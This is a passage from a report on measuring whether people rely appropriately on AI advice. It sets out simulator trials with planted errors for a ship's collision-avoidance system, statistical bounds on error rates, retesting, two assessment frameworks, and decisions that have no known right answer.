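Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

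Another experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal choice between their answers would hardly have improved on always following the AI. The experiment therefore could not show whether people and AI can do better together. A shipping company should calculate the baseline and benchmark from a small pilot before it pays for a full trial. In the same data, telling people the AI's accuracy led to a lower discrimination loss than highlighting the words behind its answer, and the reliance loss was similar.

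The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If testers treat each encounter as unique, they can "predict" its outcome perfectly afterwards, which sets the benchmark too high and exaggerates the officer's loss. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. At sea, testers could group encounters by weather and traffic, as the table does. The method allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, so it does not cover an officer who resolves a disagreement by slowing down.

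### Running the trial

A simulator trial of the collision-avoidance system could follow these steps:

1. Choose officers who resemble those who will use the system, with the same training and range of experience.
2. Plant errors of every important kind among sound recommendations.
3. Change the weather or traffic partway through, without an announcement.
4. Give officers the same time to act, and the same other duties, as on a real watch.
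5. Run comparable encounters with the officer alone and with the AI alone.
6. Write down the pass marks before the first officer starts.

The planted errors should include a boat that the system misses, a rain patch that it treats as a vessel, a fishing boat that it labels a motor vessel, and a sensible turn that it recommends based on a wrong reading. The last kind tests whether officers check the system's interpretation as well as the action it recommends. Testers should also ask officers what they saw, because a record of which displays they opened doesn't show what they noticed.

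It is difficult to choose how many errors to plant in a test. If the real system is wrong once in 50 recommendations, an officer who handles 20 encounters will probably meet no errors. If the testers plant five, she will become suspicious and check more than she would at sea. One solution is to test many officers with few errors each. Sixty officers who each handled 20 encounters with one planted error would have 60 chances in total to follow wrong advice. The error should come after a run of sound recommendations, when people are more likely to have stopped checking.

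Different sets of encounters can give different results, so the company should use several. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, every set of 15 cases included a confident right prediction, a confident wrong one, an unconfident one, and cases with conflicting displayed scores. The researchers also paid participants a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of predictions, so they gained nothing by overstating or understating their trust. The company should likewise score officers on the safety of their manoeuvres rather than on how often they agree with the system.

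Testers can change the conditions to see whether reliance follows trustworthiness. Suppose rain reduces the share of sound recommendations from 95% to 70%. Before the rain, officers accept 90% of recommendations without checking them. They accept 85% unchecked in the first five encounters after the rain starts and 50% in the next ten. The average during the rain is about 62%, which hides the dangerous period at the start. Fike and colleagues recommend following people over repeated interactions because a single error gives little insight into how reliance changes.

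In the comparison runs without the AI, the officer should have the radar, charts and window she would have on a ship that lacked it. She might remember the answer if she saw the same encounter twice, so testers should use pairs of similar encounters and vary which one comes with advice. The results show whether the officer and the AI do better together than either does alone. They may well not, since combinations of people and AI in past experiments did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If they don't, the company has to decide whether the arrangement is worth having for another reason, such as letting the officer take over when the AI's sensors fail.

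Pass marks might require officers to follow no more than 10% of wrong advice in any condition, reject no more than 15% of right advice, and act within 80 seconds. If the company sets these figures after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose ones that the system meets.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose officers complete 300 independent simulator encounters without a single harmful error. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 encounters without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With *n* trials and no errors, the upper limit is

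1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Independent trials without a harmful error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the 300 encounters include 60 in each of five conditions, the company can show only that the error rate in each condition is below about 5%. The overall limit of 1% applies to an equal mixture of the five conditions, not to a ship that spends a whole night in heavy rain. To be 95% confident that all five limits hold together, the company would have to raise each one to about 7%. Limiting the rate to 1% in every condition would take about 1,500 encounters without an error.

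The upper limit on over-reliance depends on how many wrong recommendations the officers received. If only 20 of the 300 were wrong and officers rejected all 20, their true rate of following wrong advice could still be as high as 14%. The company can multiply this rate by the system's error rate to get an upper limit on how often officers will follow wrong advice in service. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the limit is about 0.3% of encounters. This assumes that the 2% figure is accurate and that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

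Trials are also less informative when the same person does many of them. Ten officers with 30 encounters each provide weaker evidence than 60 officers with five each, because one officer's habits affect all of her results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If ρ is 0.1, ten officers with 30 encounters each count as about 77 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Sixty officers with five encounters each count as about 214, for a limit of 1.4%. A company with few officers may have to borrow some from other firms.

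### When to test again and what to record

The results of a trial apply to one version of the system, one group of officers and one set of simulator conditions. If any of these changes, there is reason to test again, though not always to repeat the whole trial.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| Model update | Run stored encounters through both versions, then test officers on those where the advice differs |
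| New conditions, such as a new route or season | Repeat the trial in those conditions |
| New staff | Test each new officer on planted errors before the first watch |
| New display or alarm setting | Repeat the encounters in which officers depend on it |

An update that makes the AI more accurate still needs testing with officers. If the update corrects the frequent, obvious errors and leaves the rare, subtle ones, officers will check less and the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

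The company can use the ship's records to decide when a new trial is due. For each recommendation, the system should record the software version, the conditions, the trust level, what the screen showed, which evidence the officer opened, how long she took and what she did. Reviewers can later take a random sample of these records and add whether the advice was sound. The company can then calculate over-reliance and under-reliance in service, and test again if either rises. A rise in the share of advice that officers accept is harder to interpret, because they may be checking less or the advice may have improved.

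*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, points out that records of these conversations show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. A ship's log similarly reveals little about what the crew believed. Planting false advice on a real watch would be dangerous, so the company should replay recent encounters in a simulator, with errors added to the system's advice.

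### Two frameworks for assessing the system

A company also needs to assess the system itself, and two published frameworks show how much such an assessment can leave out about the system's operators. Chance and colleagues propose a six-stage process. Stakeholders such as regulators, makers and users first choose which of the eight qualities matter for the system's intended use and rate the risk attached to each. Assessors then identify standards and measures, gather evidence, analyse it and display the results. If the system falls short, its developers change it and it is assessed again. A system that passes may still need monitoring in service.

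Chance and colleagues' central idea is that greater risk requires more varied evidence. One method, such as simulation, may be enough for a low-risk quality, but a high-risk one needs results from different methods that agree, such as simulation and mathematical proof. They also sketch a star rating for buyers and the public. The top rating requires evidence from at least two different methods, full compliance with standards and "extensive user trust calibration". They do not explain how to carry out or measure that calibration, which they place outside the focus of their work.

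*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates how thoroughly developers have examined a system for a particular task. An expert gives the system a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on each of five dimensions: knowledge of its performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. To receive a level, the system must meet every criterion for it.

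Two systems were rated as examples. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4 model, received level 2 for how well its performance on nuclear science questions was known, because its published test results covered science in general. PhaseNet, a program that detects earthquake waves in sensor data, received level 3 because researchers had measured its performance on the relevant Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. For usability, ChatGPT received level 3, while PhaseNet, which requires programming skills, received level 1.

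The level reflects how well a system's performance is known, so a system that performs poorly can still have a high level. A collision-avoidance system could score well if careful tests established that it was right only 60% of the time. An officer who saw "level 4" on a screen might think the system performed well, especially beside Searle's trust parameter, in which 4 means complete trust.

| | Chance and colleagues | Steinmetz and colleagues |
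|---|---|---|
| What they rate | Whichever of eight qualities matter for the intended use | Five dimensions for one task and type of user |
| How risk affects the assessment | Higher risk requires more independent methods | Users decide which level their task needs |
| Result | A plot of qualities against minimum requirements, or a star rating | A level from 1 to 4 on each dimension |
| Evidence about operators | The top star rating requires trust calibration, with no method given | Level 4 for performance requires measuring how well people do the task with the system |

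Measuring how well people do the task with the system is the closest either framework comes to the officers' trial. Even with excellent results at sea, a collision-avoidance system could not reach level 4 until someone had measured how well officers perform with it. A company can also use the two frameworks together, the first to decide how much evidence each risk requires and the second to find what is missing. Neither group reports testing whether people who see its ratings rely on systems more appropriately, so a good rating cannot replace the trial.

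### Decisions without a known right answer

All of these measures depend on someone knowing which recommendations were right. Benk and Sokol argue that many real decisions have no right answer. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches, and an AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is shorter, so the hiker's trust in the recommendation is well placed. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. A test of reliance would score the decision as a success, although the hiker might have done better to turn back or wait for the fog to clear.

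They argue that calibrating trust requires three things. Someone must know the right answer. The standard for judging the system must stay the same, but an AI can change what its user wants. The goals and options must be fixed in advance. Decisions that meet these conditions are "small-world" problems, in which people can list the possible outcomes and, at least in principle, learn their probabilities. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options or agree on the goal. Researchers often simplify a large-world problem to make it measurable, and then learn only how people handle the simplified version.

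One reply is that researchers should define the decision better. Guo and colleagues require them to state the possible situations, the information available, the choices and the value of each result. Researchers can then judge a decision by its expected result, given what the person could have known, so the hiker's bad luck does not count against the decision. They can include turning back among the choices if it is a sensible option. Benk and Sokol also cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argued in 2025 that studies with a vague decision problem can describe what people do but cannot show that they made mistakes.

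Benk and Sokol answer that the method works only when someone has already settled the problem. This is a fair objection where people disagree about goals, because assigning numbers to the results hides the disagreement. It is weaker where an organisation with the authority to set the goals has done so. A collision at sea is bad by any standard, and the collision regulations settle many questions about who should give way. Some of the operational decisions discussed so far have settled goals, some have disputed goals, and some have both.

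| Decision | Can testers know the right answer? |
|---|---|
| Is contact 12 a vessel or a patch of rain? | Yes, in a simulator or from later evidence |
| Will this power line overload by six o'clock? | Usually, by waiting or simulating |
| Does this scan show an aneurysm? | Usually, from further examination |
| Which turn keeps the ship clear of contact 12? | Yes, once the company has set a safe distance |
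| Which airport suits a flight with a sick passenger? | In part: flight times and weather have right answers, but weighing one patient's chances against the risk to everyone aboard does not |
| Should the ship enter the strait tonight or wait? | In part: the forecast can prove right or wrong, but the company must decide how much delay is worth avoiding a given risk |
| Which districts should lose power first in a shortage? | No, because people disagree about whose needs come first |

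A company can use the counts and trials described above for decisions with a known answer. For other decisions, it can test the factual parts in the same way and review how the operator reasoned about the rest. If the AI recommends entering the strait, reviewers can ask whether the master considered waiting, knew how the system weighed delay against risk, and agreed with that weighting. They should write their assessment before they learn how the voyage ended because, as Benk and Sokol acknowledge, people find it hard to call a decision good once someone has been hurt.
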